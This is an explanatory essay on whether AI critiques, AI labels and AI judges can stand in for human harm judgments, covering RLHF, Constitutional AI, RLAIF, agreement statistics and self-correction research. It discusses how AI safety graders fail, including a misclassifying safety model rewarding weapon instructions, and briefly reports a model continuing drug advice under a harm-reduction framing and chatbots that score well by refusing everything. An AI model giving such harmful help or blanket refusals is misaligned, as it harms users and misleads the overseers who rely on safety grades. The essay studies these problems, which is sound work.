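# How reliably AI critique and AI labels substitute for human harm judgments

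## Human harm labels, AI critiques and AI labels

A chatbot is a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, with further training to make its answers useful and harmless. The further training needs examples of harmful responses, which for some years developers got mainly by paying workers to read a model's responses and mark the bad ones. Language models now do much of this work. They criticise and rewrite responses, supply labels for training, and grade finished systems. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have good reason to replace them with AI labels. Whether the two are interchangeable depends on what each records and how closely they agree, and the usual measure of agreement can be badly misleading.

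### How people label harm

A human harm judgment is a person's verdict on whether a response is harmful, or on which of two responses is more harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI developer Anthropic collected comparisons between two responses. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, talked with a model and tried to bait it into harmful replies, a practice called red teaming. At each turn the model offered two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. The main batch held about 42,000 of these comparisons. The researchers did not define harm and mostly left workers to their own intuitions. When the researchers labeled a sample of the helpfulness and harm data themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

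The alternative to comparing responses is to rate them one at a time. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles, reports ratings from 0 to 4 for how successfully a worker had got the model to produce something harmful. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), people marked each response as harmless or harmful, because so many responses were equally safe that ranking them was difficult. A comparison shows which response is worse but not whether either is acceptable, so two dangerous answers can get the same label as two nearly harmless ones.

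### From labels to a reward

Developers cannot put a person beside the chatbot for every response it writes in training, so they train a second model to predict what the person would choose. This preference model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one (for red-teaming data, the preferred response is the one the worker did not pick). The difference between two scores translates into a probability:

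P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

When two responses have equal scores, the preference model gives each a 50% chance of being the human choice. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The chatbot writes a response, the preference model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the chatbot's starting version:

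reward = preference score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ is only 0.001. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labels are used only once, at the start, and the preference model then applies whatever pattern it learned from them to hundreds of thousands of responses that no worker has read.

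Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same training process but replaces the human labelers with a language model. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the model receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2. The researchers used the probabilities that the model's next word is "1" or "2" as a graded label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. The order of the candidates can affect the answer, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. These labels then train the preference model, as human labels would. Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler method without a preference model, in which the language model scores each new response from 1 to 10 during training and the rescaled score is used as the reward.

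### Three jobs for a model

A model can take over the labeling of training data from people. It can also criticise and revise an output, or judge a finished system. A mild example from *Constitutional AI* shows how the results of these jobs differ. A user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends a fictitious app for doing so.

For critique and revision, the researchers ask the same chatbot to identify what is harmful in its reply. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then ask for a rewrite, in which the chatbot advises against breaking in and mentions the legal risk. This produces two texts, an AI critique that describes the harm and a revision that can go into the training data as a model answer.

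To label the two replies, a model sees them side by side, with the app as option A and the warning as option B, and is asked which is less harmful. It outputs a pair of probabilities, such as 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. Nobody reads an explanation, and a preference model later trains on this pair along with many others.

A model acting as a judge assesses one reply from a system that has finished training. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that could be used for this. The judge considers whether the response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it helps with a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive advice without due care, then answers yes or no. It should answer yes for the app and no for the warning. The system's reported harm rate is the share of replies in the test set that get a yes.

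Mistakes have different effects in each job. A muddled critique may do no damage if the revision that follows is sound. A wrong training label becomes part of what the preference model learns. A wrong verdict on a finished system leaves the system unchanged but misinforms whoever decides whether to release it. The judge's prompt also contains a written standard, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had only their intuitions, so a judge and a worker may disagree even when both have read the response correctly.

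### What counts as an external signal

A further problem with critique is that when a model improves its own response, the improvement may come from the model's own abilities or from outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where a model revises its answer using only its own abilities. An external signal is information from outside the model being corrected, such as a human label, the result of running code, or another model's feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) makes the same distinction because gains made with outside feedback do not show that a model can find its own mistakes.

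The wifi critique is intrinsic because the same model wrote both the reply and the criticism. Criticism from a second model would have been external, even with no person involved. A finding that models fail at intrinsic self-correction is therefore not in itself a finding against a separate AI judge. Instructions are harder to classify. A request to look for racism, toxicity or illegality gives the model a standard but no verdict on the response at hand, so critique under such a request is still intrinsic in this sense. Calculators can check arithmetic and tests can check programs, but for most kinds of harm an outside verdict can come only from a person or another model. This is why the quality of AI labels matters so much to the argument over self-correction.

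### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. It is easy to compute, but it is also easy to misread. Suppose a human and an AI judge each mark 5 of 100 responses as unsafe, but only 1 response is marked by both. Their agreement rate is 92%, even though the judge missed 4 of the 5 responses the human marked as unsafe.

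| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human: unsafe | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human: safe | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 responses, an agreement rate of 92%. Yet the judge missed four of the five responses that the human thought unsafe.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

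Chance agreement is the agreement the two would reach if each kept their own rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. Both would label 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the items "unsafe" and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 "safe", for a total of 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that called all 100 responses safe would have higher raw agreement, at 95%, but it would miss every unsafe one and have a kappa of 0.

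The gap arises when harmful responses are rare, because nearly all the agreement then comes from both labelers marking the same harmless responses safe. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the effect with two vets deciding from eye examinations whether dogs were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but almost every dog passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They recommend reporting agreement separately for each category, as twice the number of cases both labelers put in that category, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. In the example of the 100 responses, this gives 96% for "safe" and 20% for "unsafe",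 which is the figure a safety team needs.

Some statisticians instead see kappa as the problem. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) found a kappa of 0.04 among three raters who agreed 84% of the time. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.88. They have a point, since a low kappa on lopsided data does not prove that the raters were careless. But AC1 is little help when the goal is to find the rare category. It is about 0.91 for the judge that found one of the five unsafe responses, and higher, about 0.95, for the judge that calls everything safe. The main problem with kappa here is that it depends on so few cases. One more shared "unsafe" label, with each labeler still marking five, would raise it from 0.16 to 0.37.

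Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works in more situations, including with any number of labelers, missing labels, and ordered scales. On the 0-to-4 harm scale, for example, 0 versus 4 counts as a larger disagreement than 3 versus 4. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. By convention, 0.80 is satisfactory and anything below 0.67 is poor. A negative value means that labelers disagree more than expected by chance. For the 100 responses, alpha is also about 0.16.

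These corrections change conclusions about AI judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with one another, but not with people. The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether English responses in areas such as financial advice were safe, but alpha was −0.04. For violence and other overt harms, agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60. The researchers advise reporting both measures. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The researchers chose kappa because they expected one label to dominate. The judges' kappas against a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75.

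### Random error and systematic drift

A single agreement figure does not show the direction of the errors. For example, alpha is low for financial advice partly because one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of those responses unsafe on the ground that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. This standard is stricter but consistent, and alpha does not separate such systematic bias from random effects, a weakness listed in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025).

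A judge might label a borderline response safe on one run and unsafe on the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends repeated trials to average out this random error. Repetition doesn't remove systematic drift, which is disagreement with human judgment in a consistent direction, so a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined judges of general answer quality. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts every time they were asked, yet they favoured one position in the pair, departing from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively.

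AI harm labels can lean toward missed cases or toward false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), which compared AI judges with human labels on questions of human rights, found that Fanar missed about fourteen cases for every false alarm when given no examples, while ChatGPT raised more false alarms than it missed cases. Disagreements can also be concentrated in one category. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), automated labels matched one human rater on 72 of 105 responses, and the rater had labeled 22 of the 33 mismatched responses "safe help". Because there was only one rater, the mismatches could reflect errors by either the rater or the automated labels.

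How much these errors matter depends on what the judge is used for. The judge in the 100-response example made four misses and four false alarms, so its labels would give a harm rate of 5%, the same as the human labels, even though it was wrong about four of the five responses it flagged. It could be adequate for estimating a finished system's harm rate, but it would be far too inaccurate for choosing which responses to train against. The judge that calls everything safe makes only five errors, but they are all misses, so its labels give a harm rate of zero.

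### Three positions

Some people argue that a capable model, given written principles, can label harm well enough to replace human labels in training and testing other models. Sceptics of self-correction argue that a model cannot reliably find and fix its own errors without an external signal. Others argue that people disagree so much about harm that there is no single human judgment for an AI label to replace.

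Experiments can address much of the disagreement. They can test whether a model that criticises its own response recognises the harm in it or merely rewrites the text in a safer style. They can also measure how often AI labels match human ones after correcting for chance agreement, and which humans they match. Where the labels differ, experiments can show whether the errors are random or systematic and, if they are systematic, how much of the bias a model learns when it trains on those labels.

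## The case that AI feedback can replace human harm labels

People who favour AI labels usually begin with the problems with human ones. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, which developers often keep private, as Bai and colleagues point out in their paper on Constitutional AI. Publishing the labels would not help much, because nobody can read that many and work out their combined effect on a model. Human labels are also hard to change. A developer who decides that the chatbot moralises too much has to pay workers to judge a new batch of responses under new instructions. With AI labels, the developer rewrites a sentence in the AI's instructions and runs the labelling again, and anyone who wants to know what the training rewards can read that sentence.

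Human labeling also requires people to look at harmful material, and red teaming requires them to get the model to produce it. Bai and colleagues call this work "rather unsavory" and hope their method will reduce the need for it.

Another advantage of AI feedback is consistency. A single model applies the same instructions to every pair of responses, while crowdworkers each bring their own standards. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers only about 63% of the time. But models are not fully consistent either. When Lee and colleagues showed their largest AI labeler pairs of summaries in both orders, it picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, so its choice in those pairs depended on the order of the summaries and not on their content.

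Bai and colleagues also argue that if AI systems come to do things people cannot easily assess, people will need other AI systems to help supervise them. They say this requires a supervising model that keeps pace with the model it supervises and stays faithful to what people intended.

This evidence would matter little if AI labels produced worse chatbots, so the case depends mostly on two experiments in which human raters judged chatbots trained on AI labels to be at least as good as those trained on human labels.

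### How Constitutional AI works

Constitutional AI starts from a chatbot that people have trained only to be helpful. It tends to follow even dangerous requests, so it produces plenty of harmful text to work on. The researchers give it 182,831 red-team prompts in the form of partial conversations. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the other 140,335 in imitation.

For each prompt the chatbot writes a reply, then a critique of the reply, then a revision, as in the wifi example. The requests for critique and revision come from a list of 16 principles, each of which pairs an instruction to criticise with a matching instruction to rewrite. Many of the principles are near-duplicates that ask about harm in general, while others ask about something specific, such as misogyny, help with crime, or unsuitability for children. The process runs for four rounds, each using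 a randomly drawn principle and starting from the previous round's revision. The chatbot sometimes wrote a critique where a revision should go, so the researchers put a few worked examples before each request.

The principle drawn for a critique can affect the revision a good deal. One prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the chatbot recommended busy hours and small items. Its first revision advised against theft and mentioned food banks. By the fourth round, the critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, so the chatbot removed the mention of the law and wrote that stealing is wrong and can hurt people. This hardly seems safer than the first revision. Bai and colleagues found that, in general, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and they saw little further improvement from later ones.

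Four revisions for each prompt come to about 731,000 model answers. The researchers then fine-tune (further train) a fresh language model to imitate these answers. They mix in ordinary helpful replies, two for each of 135,296 prompts from crowdworkers, so that the new model stays useful. Up to this point, neither a human nor a model has compared two responses for harm.

The fine-tuned model then writes two replies to each red-team prompt. Another model, the feedback model, compares them as options A and B, as in the wifi example, using one principle as a guide. The principle comes from a separate set of 16 written for choosing between replies. Under one, the model picks the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Another gives Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as examples to follow, and a few are meant to discourage preachy or over-reactive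 replies.

This produces 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, all labeled by AI. The researchers add 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people and train a preference model on both sets. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

Each pair of replies is labeled using one randomly drawn principle, so the same pair could receive different labels on different draws. Bai and colleagues accepted this because a mixture of principles gave a more robust preference model than a single principle did. The consistency that advocates claim for AI labels therefore applies, at least here, more to the whole dataset than to any one label.

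In one variant the feedback model reasons in writing before it picks a letter, which is appealing partly because people can inspect the explanation. (The critiques serve a similar purpose, though larger models revised about as well without them.) But the written reasoning also made the model almost certain of every answer, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers got better behaviour when they limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the preference model's formula, a 95% label corresponds to a lead of about three points between the two scores, and a 60% label to a lead of only 0.4. The labels in this variant therefore show which reply is worse but give very little information about how much worse it is.

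### What the tests found

Bai and colleagues first checked whether language models could pick the better of two responses. They started with 221 pairs that they had written and ranked themselves in earlier work. Models already chose correctly on well over 90% of these, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms, including some where a harmless and helpful reply should beat an evasive one.

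The combined 438 pairs were used to compare preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that simply answered a multiple-choice question. Writing out their reasoning helped the larger language models considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size), was getting close to the preference models trained on human labels, and the trend suggested that bigger models would match them.

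Constitutional AI comes closest to checking whether AI labels are correct in a fairly small test of 438 pairs. The researchers chose the correct answers themselves, based on helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. With so few pairs, chance alone could move an accuracy of around 80% by nearly four points either way. Another test asked models whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully in 254 conversations, but the researchers kept only conversations that two people had both placed at the very top or the very bottom of the harm scale. That leaves out borderline cases, where AI labels are most likely to be wrong.

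The main result comes from crowdworkers, who each talked with two different models at once and picked the better answer at every turn. The researchers collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 versions of the models. They converted these into Elo scores, which are ratings based on wins and losses, as in chess.

The model trained only on revisions was more harmless than the purely helpful chatbot, but less harmless than a chatbot trained by RLHF on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged the final model, which was also trained on AI comparison labels, significantly more harmless than the one trained on human harm labels, and it lost little helpfulness. On this evidence, critique and revision could substitute for human harm labels when combined with AI comparison labels, but not alone.

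Part of the gain comes from less evasive answers. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the chatbot trained on human labels said it could not respond, while the Constitutional AI model discussed discrimination in the criminal justice system. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive response when both were equally harmless, which favours answers like the Constitutional AI model's.

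### What people still supplied

"Without human labels" is true of the harm comparisons and of little else in the method.

| Ingredient | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Red-team prompts | 42,496 from crowdworkers, 140,335 from a model |
| Principles | Researchers |
| Worked examples for critiques, revisions and labels | Mostly researchers |
| Critiques and revisions | The helpful chatbot |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 from a model |
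| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 from crowdworkers |
| Verdict on the finished models | Crowdworkers |

People labeled about 43% of the comparisons that trained the preference model. The chatbot that wrote the critiques had also been trained to follow instructions using human helpfulness labels. Human views about harm still enter through 32 short instructions, which the researchers used in place of a large number of individual verdicts. They chose these instructions in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they think a wider group of people should redo that work before anyone relies on such principles outside research.

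Bai and colleagues say their aim is to make human supervision more efficient, and they do not claim to have made people unnecessary. They warn that their method, by reducing the need for human feedback, could make it easier for developers to release systems that people have hardly observed and that may fail in unforeseen ways.

### A direct comparison with human labels

The winning model in that experiment was trained on different labels from the other model, but it had also gone through critique and revision and started reinforcement learning from a different point. Lee and colleagues objected that this left the relative value of human and AI feedback unsettled, so they changed the source of the labels and kept the rest of the training much the same.

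The researchers worked with PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The smallest model in the family served as the chatbot and the largest as the labeler. For harmless dialogue, they took more than 40,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset, which crowdworkers had already labeled. They trained one preference model on the crdworkers' labels and another on the largest model's labels. In a short prompt, they described the labeler as an expert rater, asked it which response was more harmful, and gave it two worked examples, one about embezzlement and one about ransomware.

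Human raters then assessed the finished chatbots, with three raters for each item. The baseline is the same small model before reinforcement learning.

| Human raters' verdicts | Baseline | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 64% | 78% | 91% |
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
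| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |

AI and human labels performed about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue, and raters comparing the two chatbots' outputs had no significant preference. AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness, where training on them cut the share of harmful responses from 36% to 12%, compared with 24% for human labels. Raters can favour longer responses, but adjusting for length does not change the overall findings.

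But I would not read the 88% as proof that AI labels are better, partly because of how the raters scored it.

The harmless rate does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would score close to 100%. The labeler was also much larger than the chatbots, so some of the gain may come from small models learning from a big one. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by using a labeler no larger than the chatbot, and raters still preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time. They did not report the same test for harmlessness. They also used a language model's verdicts to help choose which version of each chatbot to send to the human raters.

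In 2023, Lee and colleagues used public price lists to estimate that labeling a pair of summaries costs $0.67 with a person and about $0.06 with OpenAI's GPT-4. The human figure assumes reading about 304 words at 11 cents per 50 words. The GPT-4 figure assumes reading 830 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 3 cents per thousand and writing 61 tokens of reasoning at 6 cents per thousand, all done twice, once for each order of the summaries. At those rates, a set as large as Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would cost roughly $122,000 to label with people and $11,000 with a model. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeling, and harm labels may not cost the same as summary labels. But the gap is more than ten to one, so AI labels would still be cheaper even if the estimate were off by a large margin.

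Lee and colleagues qualify their conclusion by warning that an AI labeler's biases can pass into its labels, and that reinforcement learning can then amplify them. They call for "extreme caution" in medicine, law and employment, where they say human experts trained to apply strict rules should be the gold standard.

### Good models from doubtful labels

In both experiments, human raters judged the finished chatbot. Neither result establishes that the individual labels were correct, because a chatbot can turn out well despite labeling errors. Random errors largely cancel out when a preference model learns from many thousands of comparisons. Systematic errors on a rare kind of harm do not cancel out, but they may hardly affect the average rating if few test prompts involve that harm.

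Lee and colleagues found that a preference model that is worse at predicting human choices can still produce a model whose outputs people rate more highly. Their AI labeler matched crowdworkers' harm labels in roughly 70% of pairs. On held-out harm comparisons, the preference model trained on AI labels matched the human choice 69.7% of the time, against 72.1% for the one trained on human labels. Yet people rated the chatbot trained with the AI-label preference model as much less harmful. For summaries, a plain labeling prompt led to a preference model that matched human choices 77.9% of the time, and a more detailed prompt led to one that matched them 74.2% of the time, but raters preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons.

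An advocate of AI labels can fairly argue that if matching the crowdworkers more closely does not make a chatbot safer, perhaps the crowdworkers' labels were a poor target. But the same numbers also mean that nobody can infer the quality of the labels from a harmless rate of 88%. That may not matter to a developer who only wants a less harmful chatbot, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants an AI judge to decide whether one particular response is harmful, because a mistake in a single judgment is not averaged out across many others.

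### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

AI verdicts are central to the safety training that OpenAI describes for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that uses a detailed safety policy for each category of harm, whereas Constitutional AI used a few general sentences. The policy on illicit behaviour, for example, is based on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not highly actionable instructions.

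Training begins with a model that reads the relevant policy along with the user's prompt, reasons about both, and writes an answer. A judge that also has the policy filters out unsafe answers. The new model then learns from the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to absorb the rules instead of looking them up. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each response for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1:

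reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose working instructions for a weapon score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Their reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer might earn 0.6. But if the safety model misclassifies the weapon instructions as safe, they earn 0.9, more than either refusal. The reward therefore depends heavily on the safety model's accuracy, and Yuan and colleagues do not state in their main text whether people or models supplied the labels used to train it.

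OpenAI used a reasoning model with access to its safety policies to grade responses to about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. To check these results, it had three to five people review the responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers used their own judgment, without seeing the safety policy. They rated 90% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as safe, compared with 85% for o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. They also found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. In a more controlled test, where two models differed only in their safety training, the model trained with the new method scored 90% for safety and the other scored 87%.

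The human reviewers and the AI grader thus agreed about which model was safer. This is more human checking of an AI judge of finished systems than either of the earlier experiments did. But the comparison is between models, and Yuan and colleagues do not report in their main results how often the grader and the reviewers gave the same verdict on the same response. That figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because the grader was applying OpenAI's rules and the reviewers were not.

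Anthropic reveals less about its training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a model released in June 2026, states that the later stages of training are meant to bring the model in line with the values in the company's constitution. It does not specify who or what labels harm during training. The company still uses crowdworkers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but the card does not break this work down by subject.

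In Anthropic's safety tests for long conversations, policy experts describe a fictional user with a goal and tactics, a Claude model plays that user, and the company grades each conversation against a rubric for its area of risk. The single-request tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of the harmful requests and refused 0.03% of the benign ones.

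Policy experts also read transcripts from every policy area and noticed problems that a pass rate would not reveal. In a conversation about conventional weapons, Mythos 5 volunteered technical background before the user's intent was clear. It also kept giving specific advice on using illegal drugs when the user presented the request as harm reduction. Anthropic responded to the drug problem by tightening the standing instructions for Fable 5, the version on general release. Here the experts find faults in the model's behaviour and adjust the rules, which is close to the role that Constitutional AI proposed for people. Anthropic's published results on harmful requests, like OpenAI's, don't include how often the experts agreed with the grading.

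That missing figure matters more as scores approach 100%, because a growing share of the remaining failures may be grading errors. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's November 2026 models, thezvi noted that some harmlessness scores had slipped and suspected that in many of these cases the model was right and the rubric was wrong. This is a guess, and testing it would require people to review the failed responses one at a time.

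## The case that models cannot correct themselves without an outside signal

Constitutional AI relies on a chatbot to criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies. Sceptics doubt that a model can do this reliably. They argue that a model must detect an error before it can correct it, and that it looks for errors with the same judgment it used to write the answer. If it took a wrong answer for a right one the first time, it will probably do so again. Revision without new information should therefore not improve answers on average. It may make them worse, because asking a model to look for problems encourages it to change answers that were right.

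Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, logic and programming, where researchers can look up the correct answer.

### Accuracy before and after self-correction

Huang and colleagues tested four models that were current in 2023. Their questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In a separate run with two of the models, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as a model got a question right.

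| Model | Task | Before | After one round | After two rounds | Correct answers supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
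| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | – |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

Without access to the correct answers, no model ended above its starting accuracy on any task. Some of the drops were tiny, such as GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of three questions out of 200 on GSM8K. But chance cannot explain the large drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that set tend to look relevant, so a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Rewording the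 request didn't help much. With the best of three versions, GPT-4-Turbo still finished half a point below its starting accuracy on GSM8K.

The results in the last column explain several earlier reports of success. Those experiments also used the correct answers, which aren't available in real use, to decide when to stop. This prevents a model from changing an answer that is already right. On a multiple-choice question, being asked to try again also reveals which option to rule out.

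Other gains came from weak first prompts. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the later request for feedback made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran the test with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53% to 61%. After they added the missing instruction to the first prompt, the model used 82% of the concepts on its first try, and self-correction lowered that to 75%.

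"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" raises a similar objection to debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K problems, debate was more accurate than a single answer, but it reached 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, applied the same standard to the wider literature. They asked whether each study had started from the best first response the model could give. Under fair conditions, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. They did find self-correction working in three situations:

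- The task is much easier to check than to do.
- Reliable outside feedback is available, for example from running code or searching the web.
- Developers have trained the model to give or use feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues count the revisions in Constitutional AI among the unfair comparisons, because nobody had told the chatbot to avoid harm in its first reply. This is a reasonable objection to calling the result self-correction. It matters less to a developer who only wants harmless text to train on, since the revised replies were less harmful whatever the reason.

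### Finding errors and fixing them

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding mistakes is the obstacle to correcting them by measuring the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple problems, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first mistake in most of them, with nearly perfect agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.979 on every task they labeled). The best model, GPT-4, found the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, only 53% of the time.

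Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it redo the solution from that step. On the object-tracking problems, it corrected 44% of its wrong answers and made 7% of its right answers wrong. The researchers concluded that models cannot find errors but can fix them once told where they are.

In Tyen and colleagues' own data, however, PaLM 2 still repaired 20% of the wrong answers on the same task when it restarted from a randomly chosen step. A second attempt can succeed even if the model has not identified the error in the first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models on maths problems and reports an extreme case, in which Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them. Hints about the location of the error made all three models worse, the opposite of what Tyen and colleagues found. The procedures may explain the difference,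 since Tyen and colleagues discarded the faulty step and everything after it, whereas a model given only a hint may still be influenced by its earlier reasoning.

So the first premise is too strong, because a model can fix an error it hasn't detected if it tries again. But if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, it has to retry both, and some of the right ones will come out wrong.

### Whether one judgment does both jobs

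The second premise predicts that a model will miss the same errors wherever they appear. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing an identical mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Tsui then measured a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 28% of errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

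The premise is wrong about these errors, because the models had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. But that hardly helps self-correction, since they failed to apply the knowledge to their own text. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that a small prompt can get models to use what they know. However, every reply in that test contained an error, so the figure doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would spoil. Huang and colleagues' results give reason to worry about that.

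Tsui also planted most of the errors, some as simple as a sum that is off by one. When the test used errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them in text presented as a user's. They missed the rest no matter who seemed to have written them. This supports the second premise fairly well for natural errors.

### When checking is easier than producing

Extra work can improve an answer without any new information, but the sceptics' conclusion also assumes that it can't. Someone who adds up a long column of figures twice, for example, may catch a mistake the second time. Critics of the sceptics usually go further and claim that recognising an error is generally easier than avoiding it.

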